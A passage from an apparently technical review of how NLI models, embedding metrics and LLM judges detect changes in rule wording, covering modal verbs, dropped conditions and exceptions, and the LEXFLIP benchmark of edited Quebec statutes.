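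Park and colleagues call this a bias, which is only partly fair. "I must play with the boy's cars" does express an obligation, however trivial, and asking whether a sentence is deontic may be asking about its wording. When the researchers asked whether an everyday sentence "mandates compliance in all cases", GPT-4o's answer was almost always no, with or without a modal word. The low scores on sentences without a modal word may matter more for rules, because policies often state duties in the plain present tense, as in "The agent asks before deleting files". A model that relies on "must" might classify this as a description and fail to match it to the same duty written with "must".

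In the results for individual words, the models' answers depended little on obligation strength. Each figure is the percentage of sentences that the models judged deontic, averaged over the models.

| Word added | Sentences about roles | Everyday sentences |
|---|---|---|
| must | 98 | 86 |
| ought to | 100 | 83 |
| should | 98 | 79 |
| have to | 95 | 64 |

"Should" scored within seven points of "must" on the everyday sentences and the same as "must" on the others. "Have to" scored lowest, although linguists class it with "must" as a strong modal. The models also labelled most sentences with "must not" as deontic, correctly, since a prohibition is a kind of duty. An LLM judge prompted only to decide whether each version of a rule states an obligation would therefore miss changes from "must" to "should" and from "must" to "must not". It would need to compare the strength of the two versions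 directly.

Replacing the modal with a weaker verb ("recommend", "want", "consider", "suggest" or "encourage") had a much clearer effect. GPT-4o then judged none of the sentences to be deontic, even those about roles. Llama 3.1 70B judged 5 percent of the sentences about roles to be deontic, Qwen2 7B 26 percent and Exaone 3.0 35 percent. So these models, from 2024, treated "should" as a duty but not "recommend". The test did not isolate strength, because "I encourage keeping samples sealed" also changes who is doing what. It also did not include "may" or "can".

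When models had to reason about a situation, adding "must" to a duty barely changed how often they said that the person still had to comply. The test used 110 scenarios in which someone could not easily fulfil a duty, such as a volunteer who is due at a food bank when a family emergency arises. Solved examples also reduced the effect of the word on the everyday sentences. When six models were given two positive and two negative examples and asked to reason, the average share of these sentences that they judged deontic fell from 88 to 28 percent, while the share for the sentences about roles stayed at 95 percent. Asking for reasoning without examples was unreliable, as GPT-4o-mini still called at least 94 percent of the everyday sentences deontic.

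### Degrees of certainty

Epistemic words matter in the conditions of rules, as in the earlier example of a user who "may be a minor". To detect a change from "may be" to "is probably", a model has to treat "probably" as entailing "might", but not the reverse.

In an early test, Wesley Holliday, Matthew Mandelkern and Cedegao Zhang (2024) evaluated 29 models on 20 patterns of inference with "if", "might" and "must". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) recounts that every model made basic errors. Even GPT-4, the strongest, contradicted itself by accepting a form of inference with "must" and rejecting a related one with "might".

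Hasan and colleagues added "probably" and wrote 14,320 yes-or-no questions for 29 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They turned reasoning off where they could. Their main measure, the competence floor, is a model's accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes or on those whose correct answer is no, whichever is lower. A model that always gives the same answer scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 0.5. Only nine models scored above 0.5, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 0.675.

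These scores understate the stronger models' ability. In one pattern, the premise is that Savir might be at a party, and the question is "Is it true that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The expected answer is no, because "might" does not entail "probably". The negated version asks whether it is *false* that this is probable, and the expected answer is yes. But "might" does not entail "not probable" either. The expected "yes" would be right only if a conclusion that does not follow were therefore false. In NLI, a conclusion that does not follow is labeled neutral, and one that is false is labeled a contradiction.

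Gemma 4 31B's results fit this explanation. It scored 100 percent when the questions asked whether a conclusion was valid or invalid, a form that avoids the confusion. On the three forms that contain it, the model scored between 85 and 88 percent, close to the 87 or so expected from a model whose only fault was to answer no to every affected question. The plain questions, without negation, are a better test, and the table shows accuracy on them in percent.

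| Model | Competence floor | Conclusion follows | Conclusion does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.675 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.642 | 99 | 65 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.570 | 89 | 87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.455 | 67 | 89 |

Sonnet 4.6 accepted about a third of the conclusions that do not follow, which would cause false approvals in a paraphrase check. GPT-5.4-mini rejected conclusions that do follow just as often. Many of the smaller models gave nearly the same answer to everything. Qwen3 0.6B answered yes to 97 percent of the plain questions whose correct answer was no, so the doubtful labels do not explain its low floor.

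The benchmark results also suggest that questions phrased with "not" are risky in a judge's prompt. Sonnet 4.6 was right 79 percent of the time when a question contained "incorrect" or "invalid", and 18 percent of the time when it contained "not correct" or "not valid". "Is it not correct that he might come?" can be a request for agreement, and the models often answered it as one. Asking a judge "Does the new rule not follow from the old one?" could cause the same misunderstanding.

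### Which "may" is it?

Before a model can compare two rules, it has to recognise whether "may" gives permission or expresses uncertainty. *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* averaged a model's vectors for "may" in each sense, then assigned each new "may" to the sense with the closer average. It did the same for "must". When a preceding sentence made the sense clear, the three larger models, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B, were right at least 93 percent of the time. Four very small models, each trained on about 5 million words, scored between 38 and 74 percent.

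Without that context, GPT-2 and Pythia mostly defaulted to the more common meaning of "may" and "must". In American English, "may" expresses uncertainty about 83 percent of the time, and "must" expresses a duty or something similar about 84 percent of the time. On isolated sentences from parliamentary debates and film subtitles, GPT-2 identified 99 percent of the uses of "may" that express uncertainty but only 26 percent of the others, which include permissions. For "must", it identified 99 percent of the duties but only 8 percent of the conclusions from evidence.

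RoBERTa did far better on the same sentences, scoring 95 percent on the permission sense of "may". This is probably because it uses the words on both sides of the verb, while GPT-2 and Pythia use only the words before it. In "The agent may delete temporary files", the only words before "may" are "the agent", which fit either sense. All three models are old and small by current standards, but many NLI models are built on RoBERTa. Including the policy's heading or the preceding rule in the comparison could help models that read only from left to right.

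## Do models notice when a condition or exception is added or dropped?

A rewording can keep a rule's modal verb and still change the circumstances in which the rule applies.

| Change | Original | Reworded rule | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition dropped | If the customer is a minor, the agent must end the chat. | The agent must end the chat. | The agent has to end chats with adults too |
| Condition added | The agent must encrypt backups. | If backups contain personal data, the agent must encrypt them. | Other backups may stay unencrypted |
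| Exception lost | The agent must not share addresses, except with couriers. | The agent must not share addresses. | Couriers no longer receive addresses |
| Exception moved | The agent must log every refund and, unless the customer objects, send a receipt. | Unless the customer objects, the agent must log every refund and send a receipt. | An objection now cancels the log as well |
| "Only" lost | The agent may issue a refund only if a manager approves. | The agent may issue a refund if a manager approves. | Nothing forbids unapproved refunds |

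Counting shared words cannot reveal the moved exception, because both versions contain exactly the same words.

The lost "only" is also difficult because people often understand "if" as "if and only if". *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example "If you mow the lawn, I will give you five dollars." Most hearers would expect nothing if they didn't mow, although the speaker could also pay them for cooking dinner. Many readers would likewise take the two refund rules to mean the same thing. Taken literally, though, the original forbids refunds without approval and the reworded rule permits refunds with approval, so neither entails the other.

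No published study appears to test NLI models, similarity scores or LLM judges on pairs of rules that differ only in whether a duty has a condition. Baral names edits used in the test on Quebec statutes, but none of them adds or removes a condition or exception. The nearest result for embedding similarity is that the drift guard Frias audited did no better than chance on instructions with a deleted constraint. The evidence for entailment models and LLMs comes from related tasks, mostly with statements of fact.

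### Why shared words mislead an NLI model

The sentence "If the customer is a minor, the agent must end the chat" contains every word of "The agent must end the chat" in the same order. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that NLI models had learned to treat this kind of overlap as a sign of entailment. A model might predict that a premise entails any sentence made from its words, any unbroken run of its words, or any complete clause inside it. In MNLI's training set, the complete-clause rule fits 1,004 pairs and fails for only 58, so relying on it causes few errors in training.

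McCoy and colleagues built a test set called HANS, in which these assumptions often give the wrong answer. They generated 1,000 pairs from each of 30 templates. In one template, the premise is a conditional and the hypothesis is its main clause. "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" does not entail "The lawyer danced", but BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 0 percent on such pairs, and three older models scored at most 2 percent. When the premise began with a word such as "although", the main clause did follow, and all four models scored at least 94 percent. The models evidently labelled the main clause as an entailment whichever word introduced the other clause.

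BERT did better when the hypothesis was the if-clause itself. It correctly labelled about half of pairs such as "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The doctor resigned" as non-entailment. Three linguists averaged 97 percent on a sample from the whole test set, so the labels generally match expert judgment.

This mistake is especially harmful in a bidirectional check. An unconditional duty ordinarily entails its conditional version, so the check can detect a dropped condition only if the model correctly judges that the conditional rule does not entail the unconditional one. Detecting an added condition depends on the same judgement, because the check compares the same two rules in the opposite order. If the model gets that judgement wrong and the other direction right, the check approves both changes. HANS does not test the other direction. A model might label the longer rule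 neutral simply because it mentions minors, and the check would then reject the rewording for the wrong reason.

### Can more training fix this?

McCoy and colleagues retrained the models on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples of the same kinds as those in HANS. BERT then did very well on HANS and no worse on MNLI than before. But it may have learned the templates rather than the meaning of "if", so the researchers ran further experiments with some kinds of example left out of the training data.

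One of these experiments retrained BERT without the pairs that test whether a sentence entails its "unless" or "because" clause. The retrained model was right about all the "unless" pairs, such as "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor", which does not entail that the senators ran. But it was right about only 3 percent of the "because" pairs, where the sentence does entail the clause. It had apparently switched from accepting both kinds of clause to rejecting both.

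In *Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments*, Richardson, Hu and colleagues (2019) generated separate datasets for six areas of logic, including conditionals. BERT, trained on SNLI and MNLI, averaged 47.3 percent across the six. A simple model trained on the new datasets but given only the hypotheses averaged 49.3 percent. A few minutes of further training on up to 3,000 examples per area raised BERT's average to 98.0 percent and lowered its MNLI score by about 1.3 points.

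The conditional templates the paper lists are easier than most rules because the premise always states whether the condition holds. "Dave visited Israel, and if Dave visited Israel, then Bill visited Russia" entails that Bill visited Russia. If the premise instead states that Dave did not visit Israel, Bill may or may not have visited Russia. A rule about minors, by contrast, does not state whether a particular customer is a minor. A model could label these templates correctly and still treat the main clause of a conditional as true when nothing states whether the condition holds.

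### What a condition leaves in place

A condition does not make everything in the main clause conditional. "If the task fails, the agent must alert its supervisor" makes the alert conditional, but most readers still infer that the agent has a supervisor. Linguists call this kind of background assumption a presupposition. Several formal theories predict a weaker presupposition for such sentences, that the agent has a supervisor *if the task fails*. This mismatch is called the proviso problem.

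Azin, Dumitrescu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?*, turned the problem into an NLI test. In one example, the premise is "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" and the hypothesis is "Theo has a wife". They expanded 900 pairs from CONFER, a 2025 dataset of conditionals, to about 8,500. RoBERTa and DeBERTa models trained on MNLI labelled all the original pairs as entailments, as people do. Llama 3.2 1B, a small LLM, matched people's judgments on 74 to 86 percent of them, depending on the type of sentence, and Gemma 3 1B did worse.

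A model that always answered "entailment" would also have scored 100 percent, because people judged all the original pairs to be entailments. The researchers therefore altered some main clauses so that the hypothesis no longer followed. For example, "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" does not entail "Matt has a wetsuit". The models correctly labelled only 24 to 52 percent of the altered pairs neutral. Even after training on CONFER, all four models scored below 4 percent on altered sentences with "again".

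A model that treats everything the main clause mentions as entailed will correctly infer that the agent has a supervisor, but it will also wrongly infer that the agent must alert the supervisor whether or not the condition holds. A model can therefore do well on presuppositions and still miss every dropped condition.

### Exceptions in contracts

The closest evidence on real rules comes from contracts. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) pairs each of 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements about what an agreement might contain, for example that the recipient may share information with employees. Annotators labelled whether each contract entails, contradicts or does not mention each statement.

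A typical clause forbids the recipient from disclosing information to anyone "except its employees or partners". The general rule alone would bar the recipient from telling an employee, but the exception allows it. Koreeda and Manning call this negation by exception. In 12 percent of contract-statement pairs, the exception is in the same sentence or list item as the general rule. In 7 percent, it is somewhere else, sometimes pages away.

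They trained their best BERT model on the contracts and tested it on pairs with and without such exceptions. For each statement, they separated contracts with the usual label (for instance, entailment) from those with the rarer, opposite label. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Place of the exception | Usual label, no exception | Usual label, exception | Rarer label, no exception | Rarer label, exception |
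|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence or list item | 91 | 92 | 77 | 40 |
| Elsewhere in the contract | 98 | 90 | 72 | 0 |

Exceptions hardly affected accuracy when the contract had the usual label, but accuracy dropped sharply when it had the rarer one, perhaps because the model defaulted to the usual label when the clause was complicated. However, the analysis used only 61 contracts, and so few had the rarer label that each of the two lowest scores must be based on fewer than ten pairs.

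Another experiment supports this explanation. When Koreeda and Manning replaced the text of each statement with an arbitrary symbol, the larger BERT's accuracy fell only from 87.5 to 84.9 percent. Since training and testing used the same 17 statements, the model could learn the typical answer to each one without reading it. A paraphrase check cannot rely on memorized answers, because every rewording is new.

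Finding the relevant clauses was part of the difficulty. When the researchers gave the larger BERT the right passages, its F1 score on contradictions rose from 0.49 to 0.62. Policies for AI systems can also state a rule in one place and its exceptions in another. A check that compares one sentence at a time could approve every reworded sentence and still miss the removal of an exception from a different paragraph.

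*LegalBench* (2023) later turned the contracts into short tasks for LLMs, in which the model decides whether an excerpt supports a statement. Many of the unsupportive excerpts are about something else, so a model can reject them by topic alone, and a high score is weak evidence that it notices exceptions.

### LLMs and hypothetical statements

Larger models from 2023 made a mistake similar to BERT's. In *LLMs' Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) used short texts about invented people and things so that the models could not answer from memory. In one text, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights if their society had been progressive. The correct reply to the question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" is that the text does not answer it.

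GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mixtral did almost perfectly on plain statements, and most of them handled simple negation well. All of them did much worse on conditionals and on modal verbs such as "might have". ChatGPT also answered some questions that it should have declined, including some on negated texts. A manual review found that in about 95 percent of these errors, it had answered as though the negation, modal verb or condition were not there.

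The wording of the question may have contributed, because it presupposes that the Zogloxians fought for something. Most models did better with a second prompt asking whether the text contained evidence for the answer. A paraphrase check is closer to that second prompt, so an LLM judge might do better than these scores suggest.

The models also missed conditions more often when the remaining statement agreed with general world knowledge. If the same happens with rules, a judge would be most likely to miss a dropped condition when the unconditional rule sounds like common sense. For example, it might miss the change from "If the customer asks, the agent must explain the fee" to "The agent must explain the fee."

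### Applying conditional rules to cases

Newer research mostly tests whether models can apply rules. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks on US federal tax, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. Each task supplies the rules, the facts of a case and a question. Models either answered directly or wrote a program in the logic language Prolog to work out the answer.

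On a subset the researchers chose for its difficulty, OpenAI's o3 had the best score for calculating tax, at 44.4 percent. It reached 90.8 percent on baggage fees when it wrote programs and was given solved examples. The researchers also examined cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93 percent of the errors came from choosing or interpreting rules incorrectly. For baggage fees, at least three quarters were numerical errors.

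A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), put the rules in a file that the model could search with ordinary command-line tools. On the hard tax calculations, GPT-5.2's score rose from 30 to 60 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 36 to 54 percent, but the score of the open model Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34 to 11 percent. Some of that drop may be due to the ten-minute limit, since late answers counted as wrong. The GPT models ran without extended reasoning, and stronger models have since appeared, so these scores probably understate what is now possible.

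Chains of exceptions have also caused errors. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 61 of 68 scenarios about certifying spacecraft crew or equipment under an invented statute. The seven errors were all wrongful rejections, and the model was wrong every time when those scenarios were rerun ten times each. A prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately reduced the wrongful rejections to four, but the model then wrongly accepted 20 other cases.

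By April, the error rate on these scenarios had dropped to 1.5 percent, although the model's name had not changed. The next change might be for the worse, so a single test of an LLM judge may not stay valid. Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which sells a competing rule engine, so their broader comparisons call for caution.

### Applying a rule and recognising its rewording

Applying a rule requires a model to find the right clause, establish the facts and sometimes do arithmetic, while recognising a faithful rewording requires it to compare two texts across all the cases they might cover. For example, the rule about ending chats with minors and the version without the condition both require the agent to end the chat if the customer is 15. The two versions differ only when the customer is an adult, so a model could apply both correctly to a thousand 15-year-olds and give the same answers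 each time.

A model may also recognize that two versions of a tax rule are equivalent and still miscalculate the tax. Its score on baggage fees therefore does not show whether it can judge paraphrases or would notice a missing "unless".

Models seem to apply a rule consistently when it is faithfully reworded. *NitiBench+* (2026) compared 13 models' answers to questions about Thai law when they used the current text and when they used the text that applied to the case. Using the current text lowered the average score by 0.45 points on the 428 questions where an amendment had changed the relevant rule (answers that agreed with the court averaged about 5). The average score stayed the same on the 331 questions where only the wording had changed.

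The strongest models were also fairly steady when Bao and colleagues shuffled the rules in their puzzles, changing their answers in at most 15 percent of cases. Neither study asked a model whether two versions of a rule were equivalent. But the models' consistency suggests an indirect check, in which a model applies the original and the reworded rule to the same cases and a program compares the answers. This would catch a dropped condition only if the condition were false in some of the cases.

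## What happens when only the legal force of a sentence changes?

The most direct test of whether metrics detect changes in obligation strength uses statutes. Baral changed the legal effect of provisions of Quebec law while keeping nearly every word the same, then scored each altered provision against its original with 13 metrics. Baral built the test set, LEXFLIP, to address a weakness in two checks that developers use to decide whether a metric measures meaning.

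### Passing the usual checks by counting words

*MeaningBERT* (Beauchemin, Saggion and Khoury, 2023) sets two minimum requirements for metrics that assess simplified text. A sentence paired with itself should score 100 percent, and a sentence paired with an unrelated one should score 0. *JUDGEBERT* (Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues, 2025) applies both checks to legal French, with a tolerance of one percentage point. Each of its unrelated pairs combines a sentence from Quebec's Automobile Insurance Act with one from its Highway Safety Code. Only pairs that scored at most 0.25 on ROUGE, a measure of shared words and phrases from 0 to 1, were kept.

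A metric could report the ROUGE score but replace any score of 0.25 or lower with zero. It would give identical sentences a score of 1 and all of these unrelated pairs a score of 0, passing both checks without using any information about meaning. Baral argues more generally that the checks cannot show whether a metric responds to wording or meaning, because both change between an identical pair and an unrelated one. LEXFLIP separates the two by changing the meaning while keeping the wording almost constant.

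### The 373 edits

Baral took sentences from the same two statutes and made one small edit to each, which gave 373 pairs. Most of the edits swap "doit" (must) and "peut" (may). Others swap the insurer and the insured, remove the negation "ne … pas", multiply an amount by ten, change "tous les" (all) to "certains" (some), or swap "avant" (before) and "après" (after). These six families make up 310 pairs. Baral reports the other 63 separately, and most swap "et" (and) and "ou" (or).

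The original and altered sentences have an average token Jaccard of 0.93, meaning that 93 percent of the distinct words found in either sentence appear in both. For example, replacing one word in a sentence of 28 distinct words gives 27/29, or 0.93. No pair in LEXFLIP falls below 0.75.

A metric could also detect an edited sentence just because it reads badly, so Baral removed pairs that failed an automatic French grammar check. The check flagged none of 400 unedited sentences.

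LEXFLIP is unusually relevant to obligation strength because it includes 193 edits to "doit" (must) or "peut" (may). But Baral lists no edits with "devrait" (should), so the test does not cover the change from a duty to a recommendation.

### Calculating the margin

Baral measures each metric by its margin. For an original sentence s, its altered version s′ and an unrelated sentence u, the margin of a metric m is

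(m(s, s) − m(s, s′)) / (m(s, s) − m(s, u))

where each score is an average over the test set. A metric that ignores the edit has a margin of 0, and one that scores the altered sentence as low as an unrelated one has a margin of 1.

BERTScore, computed with the French language model CamemBERTv2, averaged 1.000 for identical pairs, 0.982 for altered pairs and 0.193 for unrelated pairs:

(1.000 − 0.982) / (1.000 − 0.193) = 0.018 / 0.807 = 0.022

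Bidirectional entailment, computed with a multilingual NLI model called mDeBERTa, averaged 0.784, 0.265 and 0.010:

(0.784 − 0.265) / (0.784 − 0.010) = 0.519 / 0.774 = 0.67

The last column of the table gives the percentage of items for which the identical pair scored higher than the altered pair.

| Metric | Identical | Altered | Unrelated | Margin | Identical pair first (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
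| Bidirectional NLI | 0.784 | 0.265 | 0.010 | 0.670 | 93.3 |
| Backward NLI | 0.784 | 0.432 | 0.042 | 0.473 | 77.2 |
| Forward NLI | 0.784 | 0.469 | 0.043 | 0.424 | 77.7 |
| LLM judge | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.006 | 0.370 | 86.3 |
| Shared words (Jaccard) | 1.000 | 0.928 | 0.089 | 0.079 | 99.2 |
| LaBSE (embedding) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.292 | 0.039 | 100.0 |
| BERTScore, FlauBERT | 1.000 | 0.979 | 0.393 | 0.035 | 100.0 |
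| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.193 | 0.022 | 100.0 |
| Difference in length | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.718 | 0.011 | 11.3 |

All seven embedding and BERTScore metrics had margins between 0.022 and 0.039. They were less sensitive to the edits than a count of shared words, probably because a word count treats "doit" and "peut" as entirely different words, while a language model gives them similar vectors.

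Even with a perfect model, the two one-way NLI scores would have lower margins than the bidirectional score. "Doit" entails "peut", so a perfect forward check would not detect the 82 edits from "doit" to "peut". In simple sentences, it would also not detect the 42 edits from "tous les" to "certains". Together, these edits make up a third of the test set, which limits the forward margin to about 0.67. A perfect backward check would not detect the 111 edits from "peut" to "doit", which limits its margin to about 0.70. The real model's one-way margins are well below these limits, and its bidirectional margin is well below the 1 that a perfect model would reach.

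### Why ranking the identical pair first proves little

The seven similarity metrics ranked the identical pair above the altered pair every time, but this doesn't show that they detect changes in legal force. The cosine of a text with itself is always 1, and almost any change lowers it, including a harmless one. BERTScore fell by only 0.018 on average after an edit that changed a sentence's legal force, and a faithful rewording with new vocabulary would probably lower it more.

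Chen and Eger describe the same problem in research on translation metrics. Other researchers had found that recent metrics were mostly over 95 percent accurate at scoring a translation above a damaged copy of it. Chen and Eger's harder test instead checks whether a metric scores a faithful paraphrase above a near-copy that contains an error. For content errors, such as a wrong name, a wrong number or an added "not", BERTScore was right only 61 percent of the time, while two NLI metrics were right 92 percent.

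The LLM judge gave identical pairs an average score of 10.00 out of 10, but it scored the altered pair lower than the identical one in only 86 percent of cases. In nearly all of the other 14 percent, it must have given full marks to a provision whose legal effect had changed.

### Which edits were hardest to detect

Baral reports results for each type of edit as an average over all 13 metrics. These averages look low for every type because nine of the metrics' scores barely change with any edit. If those nine have the same margins on each type as they do overall, which add up to 0.295, the average for the other four metrics (the three NLI scores and the judge) is roughly (13 × the reported average − 0.295) / 4. The last column of the table gives this estimate.

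| Edit | Pairs | Average margin, all 13 metrics | Estimate for NLI and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "ne … pas" removed | 21 | 0.333 | 1.0 |
| "avant" and "après" swapped | 9 | 0.272 | 0.8 |
| Amount multiplied by ten | 21 | 0.256 | 0.8 |
| "doit" to "peut" | 82 | 0.241 | 0.7 |
| "peut" to "doit" | 111 | 0.167 | 0.5 |
| "tous les" to "certains" | 42 | 0.153 | 0.4 |
| "et" and "ou" swapped | 53 | 0.069 | 0.2 |
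| Insurer and insured swapped | 14 | 0.035 | 0.0 |

On this estimate, the NLI metrics and the judge scored a sentence that had lost its negation much like an unrelated one, but their scores barely changed when the insurer and the insured were swapped. Only 14 pairs test that swap, but it can change who has to pay. For an AI agent, an equivalent change would be from "The user must approve the payment" to "The agent must approve the payment".

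### Comparison with human ratings

Baral also compared the metrics with human ratings from FRJUDGE, a dataset that Beauchemin and colleagues published with JUDGEBERT. It contains 297 passages from Quebec home and car insurance forms, each with a simplified version by GPT-4 Turbo. Five law students rated how well each version conveyed the legal details and exceptions without misrepresenting the law. This standard is stricter than ordinary sameness of meaning. In Quebec's road law, for example, a bicycle is a vehicle but not an automobile, so "vehicle" and "automobile" are not interchangeable.

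The students first placed each version in one of three brackets: accurate (7 to 10), imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). They then started from the bracket's top score and deducted one point for each error. Even so, pairs of students gave the same score only 26 percent of the time. Three students averaged 7.61 and the other two averaged 4.34. The highest and lowest ratings were at least six points apart for 63 percent of the passages.

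Correlating each student's ratings with the average of the other four gives 0.597, a rough standard for what to expect from a metric. The table compares several metrics with the students' average rating.

| Metric | Correlation with ratings | LEXFLIP margin |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.755 | 0.370 |
| Difference in length | 0.641 | 0.011 |
| BERTScore, FlauBERT | 0.482 | 0.035 |
| LaBSE | 0.409 | 0.039 |
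| Bidirectional NLI | 0.395 | 0.670 |
| Shared words | 0.303 | 0.079 |
| BERTScore, CamemBERTv2 | 0.291 | 0.022 |

The difference in length between the original and the simplified version predicted the ratings better than any embedding, BERTScore or NLI metric, and better than a typical student. Baral attributes this to the scale, because omissions were the most common error, each one lowered the rating by a point, and omissions shorten a text. A metric can therefore agree well with these ratings and still miss a change from "must" to "may", which leaves the length the same. Across the 13 metrics, agreement with the ratings correlated with LEXFLIP margin at 0.24 (95 percent interval −0.39 to 0.75), which is too uncertain to show whether the two are related.

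JUDGEBERT is a French language model that Beauchemin and colleagues trained to predict the students' ratings. It reached a correlation of 0.74 on passages held out from training, but failed both usual checks on every pair. After they added 594 identical and unrelated pairs to the data, it passed both checks every time, and its correlation rose to 0.97.

Much of that rise probably comes from an easier test, because the new test data also included identical and unrelated pairs. BERTScore, which wasn't trained on these data, rose from 0.46 to 0.94 in the same comparison. A metric can therefore reach a very high correlation mostly by distinguishing identical pairs from unrelated ones. JUDGEBERT isn't among the 13 metrics that Baral tested on LEXFLIP, so nobody has published how its score changes when "doit" becomes "peut".

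### How the instructions affect the judge

The LLM judge agreed best with the students but had a lower margin than any of the NLI scores. Baral used deepseek-chat as the judge, with a reconstruction of the FRJUDGE scale. Changing "must" to "may" counts as one error on that scale, just like a minor omission, so it does not necessarily lower the score by much. The average score for the altered provisions was 6.69.

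Baral then gave the same model a short instruction without the list of error types. Its margin rose from 0.421 to 0.687, slightly above bidirectional NLI. Repeating a test with the same prompt changed the margin by only 0.002, so the wording of the prompt affected the judge's margin far more than chance did. The main text doesn't explain why the scale-based prompt scored 0.421 here and 0.370 in the main test. Baral also doesn't report whether the short instruction lowered the scores of faithful rewordings.

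Whatever the prompt, the judge treated the two modal edits differently. Provisions averaged 4.72 out of ten when "peut" ("may") replaced "doit" ("must") and 8.02 after the reverse edit, which is inside the students' "accurate" bracket. Baral concludes that the judge measures how serious a change is rather than whether the law is still the same. If it treated AI rules the same way, it might approve changing "The agent may refuse requests for legal advice" to "The agent must refuse requests for legal advice", which would stop the agent from giving anyone legal advice.

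Some of the high scores may be correct. French statutes often express a prohibition as "nul ne peut" (no one may), and replacing the verb gives "nul ne doit", which still forbids the action. Baral's description of the edits does not mention excluding negated sentences. If many of the 111 edits from "peut" to "doit" were made to prohibitions like this, the judge's high scores for them are correct and the asymmetry is smaller than it looks.

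### Objections to the NLI result

Baral's main positive finding is that bidirectional NLI is highly sensitive to changes in legal force. However, when sentences were paired with themselves, the model's entailment probability averaged only 0.78 and reached 0.99 for just 1.3 percent of them. The model would fail the usual identical-pair check, but Baral argues that developers should report the result of that check and not use it to exclude metrics.

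The low score for identical sentences is a more serious fault in a paraphrase check than in a diagnostic test. Every sentence entails itself, so an exact copy should score high, and a faithful paraphrase will presumably score lower than the copy. A cut-off low enough to accept most paraphrases might therefore accept many altered rules too. The margin hides this problem because it is measured from the model's own average score for identical pairs. In about 7 percent of cases, the altered provision scored at least as high as the exact copy. The low score doesn't undermine the finding that the model reacts to the edits, but it does make it doubtful that any single cut-off would work.

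LEXFLIP's lack of faithful paraphrases is a more serious limitation. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* how misleading a test without such a control can be. When they changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9 percent of the time. When they only paraphrased one sentence in each question, it changed its answer 14.1 percent of the time. Without the paraphrases, the first result would have looked like evidence of gender bias.

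Yang and colleagues recommend comparing a targeted edit with a harmless one that changes a similar share of the words. For LEXFLIP, the harmless edit could replace "doit" with "est tenu de" (is bound to). If the NLI score fell almost as far after this edit as after the targeted one, the margin of 0.67 would mostly reflect sensitivity to any change in wording. Baral acknowledges that the test needs such a control.

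Other studies only partly fill this gap. Chen and Eger's harder test includes faithful paraphrases but covers negation, not modal verbs. When Frias used an NLI model to separate faithful from altered instructions, it did little better than chance on new material. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, rewrote summaries without changing their facts and found that the scores of two NLI-based metrics still shifted moderately. LEXFLIP therefore shows that an NLI model reacts to changes in legal force, but not that it reacts more strongly to those changes than to harmless rewording.

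The similarity metrics do poorly even allowing for the missing control. Their scores barely fell when a provision's legal force changed, so a cut-off that rejected the altered provisions would also have to reject almost every other rewording.

Baral also warns that the edits resemble the contrasts in NLI training data, such as negations and opposites, so the model may be detecting their form rather than their legal effect. This objection most weakens the negation result, because LEXFLIP removes negations but never adds them, and a model could detect every removal with the negation shortcut alone. The objection is weaker for "doit" and "peut", because the standard NLI datasets contain few useful examples of modal verbs.

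No lawyer rated the edits, so each one is assumed by definition to change the law. For the modal verbs, Quebec law supports that assumption. Under section 51 of the Éditeur officiel du Québec's *Interpretation Act* (2016), "must" makes an obligation imperative, while "may" makes an action permissive. The French text, quoted in *Interprétation des lois*, likewise treats "peut" as making an action optional. The Act does not apply where it would conflict with a statute's purpose or context, so individual provisions could be exceptions. Apart from those and any negated sentences, the lack of lawyers' ratings does little to weaken the modal results. It matters more for swaps of "et" and "ou", whose effect depends on the rest of the sentence.

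LEXFLIP is not in English, which limits its NLI result more than its similarity result. English embeddings also gave altered sentences very high scores in the studies of negation and of Frias's drift guard, but Baral tested only one NLI model, which was multilingual, and an English model might do better. In Chen and Eger's tests, the best multilingual NLI metric was right about 86 percent of the time on content errors, compared with 92 percent for the English ones, although it had the harder task of comparing texts in two languages. Estimating how well these models would check an AI system's rules would require an English version of LEXFLIP with "should" and faithful paraphrases.

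## How often do entailment checks reject a faithful paraphrase?

LEXFLIP contains no faithful paraphrases, so it cannot show how often an NLI check would reject them. Nobody appears to have measured this for rules, but several studies test how consistent NLI models' predictions are when ordinary sentences are paraphrased.

### Small rewordings that change the verdict

In *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions*, Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein (2024) took pairs that an NLI model had labelled correctly and asked an LLM to rephrase each hypothesis. They kept a rephrasing only if the same NLI model judged that it and the original hypothesis entailed each other. They collected five rephrasings per hypothesis, substituted each for the original, and ran the model again.

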